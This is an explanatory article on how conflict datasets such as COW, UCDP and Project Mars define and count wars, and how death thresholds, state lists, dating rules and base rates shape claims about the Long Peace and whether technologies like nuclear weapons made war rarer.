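# How definitions of war in conflict datasets shape claims that a technology changes how often wars occur

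## What the main datasets count as a war

Conflict datasets are lists of wars and smaller armed conflicts, with dates, participants and estimates of the dead. Political scientists compile them to study how often states and armed groups fight, and why. J. David Singer and Melvin Small began the Correlates of War project (COW) in the United States, and its list of wars since 1816 is one of the oldest datasets still in use. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, publishes a new count of the world's armed conflicts every year. Several smaller lists correct these two or use other definitions.

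Writers on war and technology rely heavily on conflict datasets. Some credit nuclear weapons with the Long Peace, the absence of direct war between the strongest states since 1945. Others expect armed drones or artificial intelligence to make fighting cheaper and therefore more common. These claims are part of a wider dispute between those who think war has become rarer or less deadly, usually since 1945 or 1950 (the decline-of-war position), and those who think the record shows no lasting fall in the tendency to fight (the persistence-of-war position).

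Showing that a technology changed how often wars occur requires comparing the frequency of war with and without it, counting wars by the same rules in both cases. These rules specify what kind of violence qualifies, how many people must die, whose deaths count, which governments can be a side in a war between states, and when one war ends and the next begins. The Correlates of War project (COW), the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) and the other main datasets use different rules, chosen for reasons that had little to do with technology.

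### How many deaths make a war

Most other lists either copy the Correlates of War (COW) project's rule or react against it. *The COW Typology of War* defines a war as sustained combat between organized armed forces that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months, starting from the first day of the war. In an interstate war, each side must include a member of COW's list of recognized states. A state counts as a participant if it has at least 100 combatants killed or sends at least 1,000 personnel into active combat. Both sides must also be capable of "effective resistance", a condition that *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* uses to separate wars from massacres and riots. COW keeps other lists for extra-state wars (between a state and a non-state group outside it), intra-state wars (inside a state) and non-state wars (with no state on either side).

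Correlates of War also collects data on militarized interstate disputes (MIDs). *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014 and defines them as cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Coders rate each dispute's hostility from 1 to 5. Level 1 means a state took no militarized action, as when the target of a threat does not respond. Level 2 is a threat of force, level 3 is a display of force such as an alert or mobilization, level 4 is a use of force such as a blockade, seizure or clash, and level 5 is war.

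Only the step from level 4 to level 5 depends on the number of dead. Several level 4 clashes can add up to a war even if no single incident reaches level 5. For this reason, researchers at the University of Alabama (2023), who code militarized events one by one, dropped the separate codes for beginning and joining a war. They argue that soldiers do the same things in a clash as in a war, and that only the death toll differs.

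The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026), from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which fighting between two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. UCDP calls the conflict a war if it causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a calendar year, and a minor conflict if it causes fewer. The 25-death threshold applies to each pair of opponents, so if a government fights two rebel groups over the same issue and the fighting with each kills 20 people in a year, UCDP records no conflict. UCDP also records non-state conflict, which is fighting between organized groups, none of which is a government, and one-sided violence, which is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or a formally organized group.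 Both categories also require at least 25 deaths in a year.

Project Mars, which the political scientist Jason Lyall built for a study of battlefield performance, applies its death threshold to the whole conflict rather than to each year. According to Our World in Data's *Deaths in wars by region* (2023), it counts conflicts that are fought along clear frontlines between states with differentiated militaries (armies with specialized branches) and that cause at least 500 deaths. It includes 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011.

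The Interstate War Data follow COW most closely. In *A deeper look at interstate war data*, Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016) keep COW's rules, correct its entries and extend the list to 2013. They also add the first systematic list of interstate wars since 1816 with at least 500 battle deaths.

| List | What it covers | Minimum deaths | Whose deaths | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COW interstate wars | Sustained combat with a COW state on each side | 1,000 in twelve months | Combatants, including deaths from wounds and disease | 1816–2007 |
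| COW militarized interstate disputes | Threats, displays and uses of force between COW states | None for levels 1 to 4; 1,000 for level 5 | Combatants | 1816–2014 |
| UCDP state-based conflict | Fighting over government or territory with a state on at least one side | 25 in a calendar year; 1,000 for a war | Combatants, and civilians killed in the fighting | 1946–2025 |
| UCDP non-state conflict | Fighting between organized groups, none a government | 25 in a calendar year | Combatants, and civilians killed in the fighting | 1989–2025 |
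| UCDP one-sided violence | Deliberate killing of civilians by a government or organized group | 25 in a calendar year | Civilians | 1989–2025 |
| Project Mars | Conventional wars with clear frontlines | 500 over the whole war | Combatants killed in the fighting | 1800–2011 |
| Interstate War Data 1.1 | COW's interstate wars, corrected, plus smaller ones | 1,000, with a second list from 500 | Combatants | 1816–2013 |

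The choice of death threshold alone can change the number of conflicts counted severalfold. For 2025, *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active state-based conflicts, while Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states* counts 13 that reached 1,000 deaths.

### Which deaths count

COW's "battle deaths" include soldiers who later died of their wounds and soldiers who died of disease in the war zone, because most records do not separate the causes. They exclude all civilians. Project Mars includes only combatants who died in the fighting. UCDP leaves out deaths from disease and starvation but includes civilians who die in crossfire or indiscriminate bombing (Pettersson 2026, *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook*). It counts civilians killed in deliberate attacks by an armed group separately, as one-sided violence.

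The datasets can classify the same conflict differently even when nobody disputes the facts. A campaign in which 400 soldiers die in battle and 700 die of cholera in camp counts as a war under COW but falls short of Project Mars's threshold of 500 battle deaths. A siege in which shelling kills 200 soldiers and 900 civilians within one calendar year counts as a war under UCDP but is too small for COW or Project Mars.

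Death counts are rarely so clear, because governments have reasons to hide their own losses and to inflate or play down the enemy's. Sarkees notes that one source may give a figure two or three times as high as another. When a source reports only total casualties, dead and wounded together, COW's coders assume three wounded for every death, a ratio that goes back to a study of nineteenth-century wars. They therefore count a report of 4,000 casualties as 1,000 deaths, which is exactly the threshold.

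The datasets also differ in which death estimate they use when sources conflict. According to Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths*, Project Mars applies its threshold to the highest plausible estimate, while UCDP uses a best estimate and takes the lower figure if no source is more reliable. If two equally reliable sources report 300 and 600 deaths, Project Mars counts the war because 600 meets its threshold, while UCDP records 300 deaths.

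These details have affected the argument over whether war is declining. An earlier article had used COW data to claim that the risk of death in battle stayed roughly constant from 1816 to 1997. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett (2006), in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle*, traced that result to irregularities in COW's death figures. Using revised figures for 1900 to 2002, they found that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War. This does not show that wars became less frequent, because the number of wars can stay level while deaths fall.

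The number of wars in a dataset can also grow because a coding rule changes. Small and Singer at first counted an extra-state war, usually a colonial one, only if the state's own side suffered at least 1,000 deaths a year. COW now also counts deaths on the other side, and Sarkees reports that this significantly increased the number of extra-state wars. A researcher who combined an old edition for the early years with a new one for the later years would find a rise in colonial warfare that came entirely from the change in coding.

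### Who counts as a state

A war counts as interstate only if both sides are states, so a dataset must first decide which countries are states. *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0* (Noonan and Teorell 2023) describes how COW does this. Before 1920, a country counted as a state if it had a population of more than 500,000 and diplomatic missions at the rank of chargé d'affaires or higher with both Britain and France. After 1920, it counted if it belonged to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or if it had a population of 500,000 and recognition by two major powers.

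The early rule produces some odd results. Argentina declared independence in 1816 but enters COW's system only in 1841, so COW classifies its 1826–1828 war with Brazil as a non-state war. Afghanistan enters the system only after its 1919 treaty with Britain, so COW classifies the British invasion of 1839–1842 as an extra-state war.

Other scholars have compiled broader lists of states. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward require a population of at least 250,000, a relatively autonomous administration, and acceptance as a distinct entity by local actors or by the state on which the territory depends. UCDP uses their list. The International System(s) Dataset by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths sets a minimum population of 10,000 and includes many African and Asian states that European powers later conquered.

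Noonan and Teorell reclassified COW's wars up to 1945 using the Butcher and Griffiths list of states. Ninety wars became interstate wars, 66 of which COW had classed as extra-state and 24 as non-state. COW lists 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007, so the change nearly doubles the number. COW has no interstate wars from 1836 to 1845, but in the Historical Conflict Dataset that decade has the third-highest number of any.

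Nearly all of these changes affect the period before the twentieth century. The lists of states converge after 1900, and Noonan and Teorell reclassified no war after 1926. A wider list of states therefore raises the count of interstate wars in the nineteenth century and leaves the count for the nuclear age almost unchanged, which strengthens the case, on a raw count, that interstate war has declined. But it also adds many more states to the earlier period, so the number of wars per state may change much less.

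The underlying disagreement is about which nineteenth-century wars to compare with later ones. The Ashanti Empire, whose population peaked at around three million, fought Britain repeatedly from 1824 on, and those wars are missing from COW's interstate list only because of the lack of embassies. Leaving them out looks like a plain error. But many of the added wars are colonial conquests, and someone who asks whether nuclear weapons stopped states from fighting one another may reasonably doubt that the conquest of a neighbour without modern arms is the right comparison.

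### Where one war ends and another begins

Coders also have to decide which battles belong to the same war. COW ignores pauses of thirty days or less. If a truce lasts longer than that but no more than a year, COW records a break within a single war, as it does for the Second Schleswig-Holstein War of 1864, in which a truce lasted two of the war's six months. If fighting resumes after more than a year, COW records a new war. A war also ends once twelve months pass without 1,000 battle deaths.

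COW closes a war and opens another when the main combatants change. Coders identify the party on each side doing "the bulk of the fighting", measured by the number of enemy dead it causes. COW codes the American-led invasion of Iraq as an interstate war from 19 March to 2 May 2003, followed by an extra-state war between the coalition and the Iraqi resistance. It codes the Vietnam War as a civil war from 1960 and an interstate war from 1965, when the United States began bombing the North.

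Sarkees identifies the main combatants by deaths inflicted rather than deaths suffered, so that a state that fights with bombs or missiles and loses few people still counts as one. But a government that attacked only with remote weapons, lost fewer than 100 people and sent fewer than 1,000 into combat would probably fail the separate test for taking part in a war, and the war might then drop off the interstate list.

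Coders build MIDs by recording single incidents and grouping those that share the same states, issue and period into one dispute. The count therefore depends on whether they treat a long quarrel as one dispute or three. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* proposed removing 373 disputes, almost 15 per cent of the total, some of them because they were part of other disputes.

UCDP treats fighting between the same parties over the same issue as one conflict, however long the gaps. If fighting resumes after a year or more below 25 deaths, UCDP records a new episode of that conflict.

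The grouping rules matter most for the difference between an onset and an ongoing war. An onset is the start of a new war or conflict, and an ongoing war is one that continues from the year before. COW dates the interstate phase of the Vietnam War from February 1965 to April 1975, which gives one onset and eleven calendar years of war. A weapon that made wars last longer would raise the number under way each year without causing more wars to start, so a study of what starts wars should count onsets.

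Researchers also have to choose when a conflict began. For the conflict over Eritrea, they can defend either 1961 or 1964. The first battle-related deaths came in September 1961, but Pettersson notes that UCDP did not record as many as 25 until 1964.

### An invented border war under each rule

Suppose two neighbouring states, both on every list of states, fight over a strip of land. The fighting begins on 1 November, kills 600 soldiers by the end of December and another 700 in January and February, and then stops for good. Both countries have modern armies, the frontline is clear, and each side loses several hundred soldiers.

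COW counts this conflict as one interstate war that began in the first year, because 1,300 combatants died within twelve months. It is also one militarized dispute at hostility level 5. It easily meets Lyall's rule for Project Mars and belongs on both lists in the Interstate War Data.

UCDP counts deaths by calendar year. If fighting that continues past New Year kills 600 people in the first year and 700 in the second, UCDP records two years of minor conflict and no war, because each total is between 25 and 999. If the same battles had all taken place between September and December, UCDP would have recorded a war. Pettersson gives a smaller example: thirty deaths between June and September are enough for UCDP to record a conflict that year, but thirty deaths between November and February may not be enough in either year.

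The UCDP data include a partial remedy, a variable that shows whether a conflict has passed 1,000 deaths in total since it began. For the border war, this variable is zero in the first year and one in the second. A researcher who used it to define war would count the border war but date it to the second year, while COW dates it to the first.

If shells and crossfire also killed 500 civilians during November and December, UCDP's total for the first year would rise to 1,100, making the conflict a war in that year and a minor conflict in the next. Its classification in COW, Project Mars and the Interstate War Data would not change, because they leave out civilian deaths. If soldiers had instead rounded up and shot those 500 people, UCDP would have recorded the deaths as one-sided violence, and the fighting would still have stayed below the level of war in both years.

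A truce can have a larger effect. If the two armies stop on 31 December, keep the peace for thirteen months, and then fight the second round in February and March, COW's rule treats the fighting as two separate bouts, with 600 and 700 dead. Neither reaches 1,000, so the war disappears from the interstate list. UCDP still records two years of minor conflict, but as two episodes separated by a year without fighting.

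In every version, 1,300 soldiers die. Most real wars are not this close to a threshold, and every dataset counts a war with 100,000 dead, however the deaths fall across calendar years. But very large wars are rare, and many of the cases that determine whether war has become more or less frequent are near a threshold.

### Errors and shared sources

Coders also make mistakes in applying their own rules. Reiter, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked COW's 95 interstate wars against COW's own criteria. They found that more than 30 per cent needed revision in the coding of whether the war existed, who took part, who started it or how it ended.

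The 30 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for claims about frequency. It includes errors such as a wrong initiator or outcome, which leave the number of wars unchanged, so it does not show how many entries should be removed. Errors in the list of participants are more serious, because many studies of nuclear weapons count pairs of states at war, and one wrong participant in a large coalition war can add or remove several pairs. Reiter and his colleagues also split the large multilateral wars, including both World Wars, into their component wars and recorded which states each participant actually fought.

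Agreement between datasets gives only limited reassurance because some of them share sources. Our World in Data notes that Project Mars draws on both COW and UCDP, and that several datasets rely on the same encyclopedias of war. Reiter and colleagues advise against relying on military encyclopedias, since estimates of battle deaths vary widely and come from sources of uneven quality. Coverage also varies over time, because UCDP includes a conflict only when its coders are fairly sure of the facts. Pettersson acknowledges that this makes conflicts in earlier decades and poorer countries less likely to be included. Some of the recorded increase in small conflicts since the 1950s may therefore reflect increased reporting.

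### From a count to a rate

A rate is a count divided by exposure, the amount of opportunity for the event to happen. The simplest exposure is time. COW's 95 interstate wars over the 192 years from 1816 to 2007 come to 0.49 a year. But there were far fewer states in 1816 than in 2007, so researchers often also divide by the number of states, or by the number of pairs of states, because a war between states needs at least two.

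Whether war appears to have become rarer can depend on whether wars are counted per year, per state or per pair of states. Suppose wars keep starting at one every two years while the number of states grows from 50 to 200. The rate per year stays the same, but the rate per state falls to a quarter of what it was. The number of pairs among n states is n(n − 1)/2, so it grows from 1,225 to 19,900, and the rate per pair falls from about 0.0004 a year to 0.000025, roughly a sixteenth. With correct arithmetic, one writer could report that war is as common as ever and another that it has almost vanished.

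Counting wars per pair of states accounts for the greater number of possible conflicts in a world with more states. But most of the new pairs, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, could hardly fight even if they wanted to, so including them lowers the rate without adding to the risk of war. Many studies therefore keep only relevant pairs, those whose members are neighbours or include a major power.

The Second World War is one event in a list of wars but many events in a list of warring pairs of states. For its list of pairs, Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* requires each state to suffer at least 100 battle deaths against the other or to deploy at least 1,000 troops against it, which excludes allies that were only formally at war.

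The base rate is how often wars occurred per year, or per pair of states per year, in the comparison period. Researchers use it to estimate how many wars to expect if the technology made no difference. COW lists no interstate wars from 1836 to 1845, so if a new weapon had spread through Europe in 1836, its supporters could have wrongly credited it with the absence of interstate wars over those ten years.

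Any claim that a technology changed the frequency of war therefore rests on five choices:

1. The event. It may be the onset of war, a year of war or a militarized dispute, and it may or may not require a state on both sides. Of the 65 conflicts that Rustad counts for 2025, only eight were between states, so a study of interstate conflict leaves out the other 57.
2. The threshold. A technology that kept clashes small would reduce the number of wars with 1,000 dead and might raise the number of conflicts with 25.
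3. The exposure, whether years, states, all pairs or relevant pairs.
4. The comparison period, which supplies the base rate. Starting just after a world war, or just before one, gives very different expectations.
5. The date at which a state counts as having the technology. A nuclear state may count from its first test, from its first usable weapon or from the day it announced one. For drones the candidates include the first purchase and the first strike, and for AI, which armies adopt piece by piece, it is hard to name a date at all.

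The fifth choice can interact with the others to change whether a war appears to begin before or after a technology arrives. Suppose one of the two states in the border war receives its first armed drones on 1 January, halfway through the fighting. By COW's dating, the war began in November, when neither state had drones. A researcher who relied on UCDP's running total would date the war to the second year and record it as one that began after one side had them.

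## Great-power war since 1945 and the choice of base rate

The best-known claim that a technology made war rarer credits nuclear weapons with the Long Peace, the period without great-power war that some writers date from 1945 and others from the end of the Korean War in 1953. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a leading advocate of the view that war has declined, uses the later date in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*. Few people dispute that record, but there is disagreement about how surprising it is, which depends on how often great powers fought each other before.

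### Gaddis and the Long Peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period in his 1986 article *The Long Peace*, which gave several reasons why two hostile superpowers had avoided war for four decades. A system with two dominant powers was simpler to manage than the system of several powers in 1914, because neither side's security depended on keeping a particular ally. The United States and the Soviet Union were far apart and traded little, so they had few direct quarrels. Nuclear weapons made both governments cautious, and satellites made a surprise attack harder to hide. Each side had also learned to leave the other's sphere of influence alone.

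Nuclear weapons were therefore one of several elements in the original argument. American Diplomacy's *The New Cold War History* (1998) adds that the weapons stabilized the Cold War but probably also prolonged it. Gaddis also had reservations about the word "peace". He doubted that people who lived under Metternich or Bismarck thought of their times as peaceful, although later historians do.

The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the absence of great-power war after 1945. In his view, the memory of the Second World War was frightening enough to deter another, and the victors were too content with what they held to risk one. Robert Jervis replied that a government can have some hope of winning a conventional war with bearable losses, while a nuclear war would quickly ruin the victor as well.

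### Korea and the list of great powers

Most calculations about great-power war are based on a list that the political scientist Jack Levy published in 1983. Levy extended COW's approach back to 1495 and recorded every war up to 1975 that involved a great power. The list has 119 wars, 64 of which had at least one great power on each side, and the political scientist Joshua Goldstein reprints it in *Data Analysis 3*. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy 1994) gives the threshold for the earlier centuries as 1,000 deaths among all participants.

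Levy treats China as a great power from 1949, and COW does so from 1950. Korea is therefore a great-power war on Levy's list, with China on one side and the United States, Britain and France on the other. In *The Long Peace*, a reply to Gaddis and his successors, Siverson and Ward (2002) describe how J. David Singer avoided this problem by questioning whether China had really become a major power before the war and by limiting his claim to a "central system" that left China out. They object that Singer and Small had abandoned that category for the years after the First World War.

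Pinker calls Korea a marginal case. China's great-power status in 1950 may have been marginal, but the war was large. Levy puts great-power battle deaths in Korea at 955,000, more than in all but six of his 119 wars.

Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, notes that the Interstate War Data, which he helped compile, include the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, where Soviet pilots fought American aircraft. If that is enough to count as participation, the two superpowers fought each other during the Long Peace. Siverson and Ward, using COW, write that the two countries have never fought a war. Levy's list also conflicts with that claim, since it places both in the Russian Civil War of 1918–1921.

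The date from which a dataset counts a state as a great power also affects the nineteenth-century record. Levy counts Japan from 1905, so its war with Russia in 1904–1905 does not interrupt the peace between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. COW counts Japan from 1895, so the same war does interrupt that peace.

### Two calculations from one list

Based on the frequency of great-power war from 1495 to 1945, Pinker estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that the 65 years after 1945 would contain at most one such war. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen explains in *Is War Declining?* (2021) that Pinker used a Poisson process, a model in which wars start independently of one another at a constant average rate.

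The figure can be reproduced from Levy's list of 63 great-power wars before 1945, or about 0.14 a year. At that rate, 65 years should contain about 9.1 wars. In a Poisson process with that average, the probability of no war is e^−9.1 and the probability of exactly one is 9.1 × e^−9.1, for a total of 0.0011.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist and the best-known defender of the persistence-of-war position, reached a very different result in *Only the Dead* (2019) by putting the chance of a great-power war at 2 per cent in any year. The chance of seventy years without one is then 0.98^70, or 24.3 per cent. He concluded that researchers would need about 150 such years to reject the hypothesis that the underlying rate had not changed, because the chance of a run that long is 0.98^150, or 4.8 per cent, just under the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

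Mogensen could not see why two writers who both relied mainly on Levy disagreed so sharply. He rightly ruled out their different formulas as the cause. Braumoeller used a binomial model, which gives each year a fixed chance of war, and for rare events it gives almost the same results as a Poisson process. At Braumoeller's rate, the chance of seventy years without war is 24.3 per cent under the binomial model and 24.7 per cent under the Poisson.

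The gap arises because the two men count different wars, which gives them rates of 0.14 and 0.02 a year. Braumoeller's book cites Levy's list and also page 146 of Goldstein's book, which reprints a table of "general wars", the large struggles over who will dominate the international system. Levy's version has ten of them in five centuries, or 0.02 a year, which is almost certainly where the 2 per cent comes from.

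Braumoeller's other descriptions of his work support the same reading. The Mershon Center's summary of his research, *An End to War?*, gives the figure as two "systemic wars" per century. In a Popular Science interview, *Is War Really In Decline?*, he said he meant "really really big wars" such as the two world wars.

The table of general wars has ten entries, compared with Levy's 63 great-power wars, because it merges some wars and omits most of the others. It counts the Thirty Years' War once, while the longer list divides it into four wars, and it combines the French Revolutionary Wars with the Napoleonic Wars. The omitted wars include the Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War. The table also omits the Korean War, so Braumoeller could treat the whole period since 1945 as peaceful.

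Both calculations are correct for the wars they cover. Pinker showed that direct wars of any size between great powers became much rarer than their 450-year average, and Braumoeller showed that seventy years without a war on the scale of either world war is not unusual. The results seem to contradict each other only because both men used the term "great power" war for the different sets of wars they counted.

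Braumoeller's test also had no statistical power, so it could not have detected a real change. If nuclear weapons had abolished systemic war completely in 1945, the record would still have been seventy peaceful years, and the test would still have returned 24.3 per cent. It could not give a positive result before the 2090s. Braumoeller also told Popular Science that the historical average might be as low as one big war per century, in which case the wait would be about 300 years. His result is therefore weak evidence against a decline. Seventy peaceful years are about four times as likely if the risk had vanished as if it had stayed at 2 per cent a year, which is mild evidence that something changed.

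This calculation allows for chance, so it does not deserve Braumoeller's complaint, in *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, that almost none of the data analysis behind the decline-of-war position does. Levy made a similar calculation in 1991. Siverson and Ward quote the result, a probability of about 0.005 that the leading states would go 44 years without a war. That implies a rate of about 0.12 wars a year, close to Pinker's.

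### Which centuries to compare

Pinker's figure relies on a Poisson process, which assumes a constant rate, but the rate in Levy's list was falling long before 1945. Of the great-power wars in the list, 27 began before 1600, 17 in the seventeenth century, 10 in the eighteenth, 5 in the nineteenth and 4 between 1900 and 1945. Goldstein found only three years without a great-power war between 1511 and 1606, whereas most years after 1815 had none. The wars also became shorter and far deadlier. Goldstein suggested that a new era might have begun around 1945, with even fewer great-power wars but more severe ones.

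Using a 450-year average as the base rate therefore makes a decline that had mostly happened by 1815 look as if it happened after 1945. Pinker knew of this objection and offered two more figures that start in 1815, a choice he thought was biased against him because the decades after Napoleon were peaceful. But these figures cover other kinds of war. One is a probability below 0.004 of at most four wars with a great power on at least one side, and the other is a probability of 0.0008 of at most one war between European states.

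Pinker seems to have counted great-power wars more strictly after 1945 than before it. Levy's list has 26 wars involving a great power from 1815 to 1945, and at that rate the probability of four or fewer in 65 years is about 0.004. But Pinker's count of four after 1945 is too low by Levy's standard, since Levy lists five such wars between 1945 and 1975 alone: Korea, the Soviet invasion of Hungary, the Sinai War, the war between China and India, and Vietnam.

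The obvious comparison, with great-power wars since 1815, gives a less dramatic answer. Levy counts eight between 1816 and 1945. At that rate, 65 years should contain about four, and the chance of at most one is 9 per cent. Siverson and Ward's list, based on COW's major powers, has nine in the same years because it leaves out the Russian Civil War but adds the Russo-Japanese War and a 1938 border war between Japan and the Soviet Union. With nine wars, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

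| Wars counted | Base period | Number | Rate per year | Since 1945 | Chance of so few in 65 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power wars (Levy), as in Pinker | 1495–1945 | 63 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same, without wars against the Ottoman Empire | 1495–1945 | 48 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Great-power wars (Levy) | 1816–1945 | 8 | 0.062 | 1 | 9% |
| Major-power wars (COW) | 1816–1945 | 9 | 0.069 | 1 | 6% |
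| General wars (Levy), as in Braumoeller | Five centuries | 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 27% |

The table includes the Ottoman row because Goldstein ran his analysis with and without those wars, reasoning that the early Ottoman Empire arguably stood outside the European system. Leaving them out makes little difference, but starting the base period in 1816 or counting only general wars makes a large one.

These percentages also change with time. Pinker's 65 years ended around 2010, and by 2026 the stretch had reached 81 years. Over 81 years, the chance of at most one great-power war falls to 4 per cent with Levy's eight wars and 2 per cent with COW's nine. However, eight wars are a small sample for estimating a rate. In a test that allows for this by scattering the nine wars since 1816 at random, at most one falls in the last 81 years about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence for a fall after 1945 is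 suggestive, and it gets stronger with each decade without a great-power war.

Siverson and Ward go further and deny that the Long Peace is remarkable. They treat each pair of major powers as an opportunity for war, and count an average of 19.9 pairs between 1871 and 1913 but only 11.8 between 1947 and 2000. Yet each period contained one war in East Asia that some lists leave out. They also find that about a third of the 2,660 years of peace between pairs of major powers since 1816 fall into unbroken runs of 42 years, the length of the Cold War as they date it.

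They answer the objection that those pairs were friends by citing Britain and France. The two countries stayed at peace with each other from 1816 to 1940 despite arms races, colonial disputes and an invasion scare serious enough that Britain built coastal fortresses.

Siverson and Ward's argument about pairs of states is weaker than it looks. The Long Peace is a claim that every pair stayed at peace at once, and that is much less common over 42 years than a single pair staying at peace. Their comparison of whole periods also stops in 1913. They describe 1914 to 1945 as an interruption in two generally peaceful centuries, but the Long Peace looks exceptional largely because of those years, so leaving them out of the base rate assumes that it is not exceptional.

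### How many wars nuclear weapons might have prevented

The base rate also determines the size of the shortfall in great-power wars that nuclear weapons might explain. By Pinker's count, nine such wars would have been expected in the 65 years after 1945 and one occurred, a shortfall of eight. The shortfall is about three by Levy's count since 1816 and only one by Braumoeller's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

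Anyone testing the nuclear claim should probably count the events Pinker counts, but over a later period. Nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent any direct war between the strongest states, including one the size of the Franco-Prussian War, so counting only the ten largest wars makes little sense. But how often sixteenth-century dynasties fought is a poor guide to what the United States and the Soviet Union would have done without the bomb. This combination gives the middle rows of the table, where the result is so close to the conventional threshold that counting or excluding one war can move it across. If Korea did not count, for example, the 9 per cent in Levy's row would fall to 2 per cent.

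Korea is also a problem for the nuclear claim because China, which had no nuclear weapons in 1950, fought the United States, which did. Supporters can reply that deterrence between great powers requires weapons on both sides. The relevant period then starts no earlier than the first Soviet test in 1949, and for China no earlier than its own test in 1964. This leaves a shorter peace to explain, and a shorter peace is more likely to occur by chance.

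### Several causes with the same date

Even a clear break in 1945 would not show that nuclear weapons caused it, because much else changed within a few years. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union replaced a system of several competing powers. Allied armies occupied Germany and Japan, and both countries later became Western allies. Governments founded the United Nations, trade among the Western states began to grow, and tens of millions of people had just died in the most destructive war in history.

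A single series of years cannot separate the effect of nuclear weapons from the effect of the United Nations. If a researcher records, for each year since 1816, whether any state had nuclear weapons and whether the United Nations existed, both variables are zero through 1944 and one from 1945 on. No statistical method can estimate separate effects for two identical variables. Any other explanation that starts in 1945 and continues to the present would fit the data equally well.

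Writers on both sides of the dispute prefer explanations other than nuclear weapons. According to Michael Spagat, an economist who reviewed Braumoeller's book, Pinker describes a jagged, mostly post-1945 decline and attributes it to changes in the human environment, such as the growth of commerce and of effective states. Pinker doubted that nuclear weapons explain the Long Peace. Reiter emphasizes democracy, trade and international organizations, though he also credits deterrence with containing North Korea since 1953. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Braumoeller said that patterns of international order, such as the Concert of Europe and the American-led liberal order, predict variations in conflict much better than general human progress does.

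Bipolarity cannot fully explain the absence of great-power war, because the great powers have not fought one another in the 35 years since the two-power system ended in 1991. Shared democracy cannot either, because neither the Soviet Union nor China was a democracy. Nuclear weapons were present throughout, so they remain a possible explanation, but so do the United Nations and the American alliances.

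Siverson and Ward point out that treating the Long Peace as unique leaves researchers with a single case, which cannot show which of its features mattered. The United States and Russia are the pair of states at the centre of the nuclear argument, but COW lists no war between them before 1945, so comparing the years before and after the bomb shows no change. Researchers have therefore compared pairs of states with and without nuclear weapons in the same years.

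## The Long Peace in two lists of wars

Wars between great powers are so rare that including or excluding the Korean War can decide a test's result. Lists of all wars contain many more cases, and researchers have used them to test whether war in general became rarer after the Second World War. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested COW's interstate wars and found that chance could easily explain any apparent change. The economist Michael Spagat and two co-authors tested Project Mars and found a fall that chance would produce less than once in ten thousand tries. The results differ mostly because the two lists include different nineteenth-century wars and the researchers set different minimum sizes for the wars they counted.

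### Clauset's test on the COW list

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested a model that the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s. In this model, wars start at a constant average rate, as in the Poisson process that Pinker used, and their sizes follow a power law that doesn't change over time. COW's 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 fit the model well. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between starts, which range from 0 to 18 years, look like those of a random process.

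In a power law, the chance that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about three in ten of the wars that pass 10,000 deaths also pass 100,000, and about three in ten of those pass a million. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because extreme cases are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. The median interstate war on the list killed 7,900 combatants, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*).

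Clauset illustrates the idea with heights. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be about 17 centimetres tall. A line of these people would have long runs of tiny ones between giants, and a few decades without a huge war might be a similar run.

His test works as follows:

1. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, which means at least 26,625 battle deaths. Twenty-four wars qualify.
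2. He kept the real starting years of all 95 wars.
3. He gave each war a new size, drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, with repeats allowed. In the resulting simulated history, the date of a war has no bearing on its size.
4. He generated many such histories and counted those with a stretch of at least 64 years that had five large wars or fewer. The real record has such a stretch from 1940 to 2003.

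Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years afterwards. Clauset concluded that a lull of this kind is entirely typical when nothing has changed, and about 62 per cent of the simulated histories had one. The violent years before the lull were not especially unusual either. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and about 11 per cent of the simulated histories had a burst at least that intense.

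Clauset then asked how long the lull would have to last to be convincing. He extended the simulated histories past 2003 at the old rate, and the real record at one large war every 12.8 years. The real record fell below 95 per cent of the simulated ones only after about 100 more years. Assuming no large wars at all after 2003 brought that date forward by only a few decades.

### What the 62 per cent measures

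The 62 per cent is the chance of finding a quiet stretch somewhere in 181 years. The chance that the years from 1940 to 2003 would be so quiet is much lower. COW lists 39 interstate wars that began in those years. If each had a 24-in-95 chance of being large, we would expect about ten large wars, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5 per cent.

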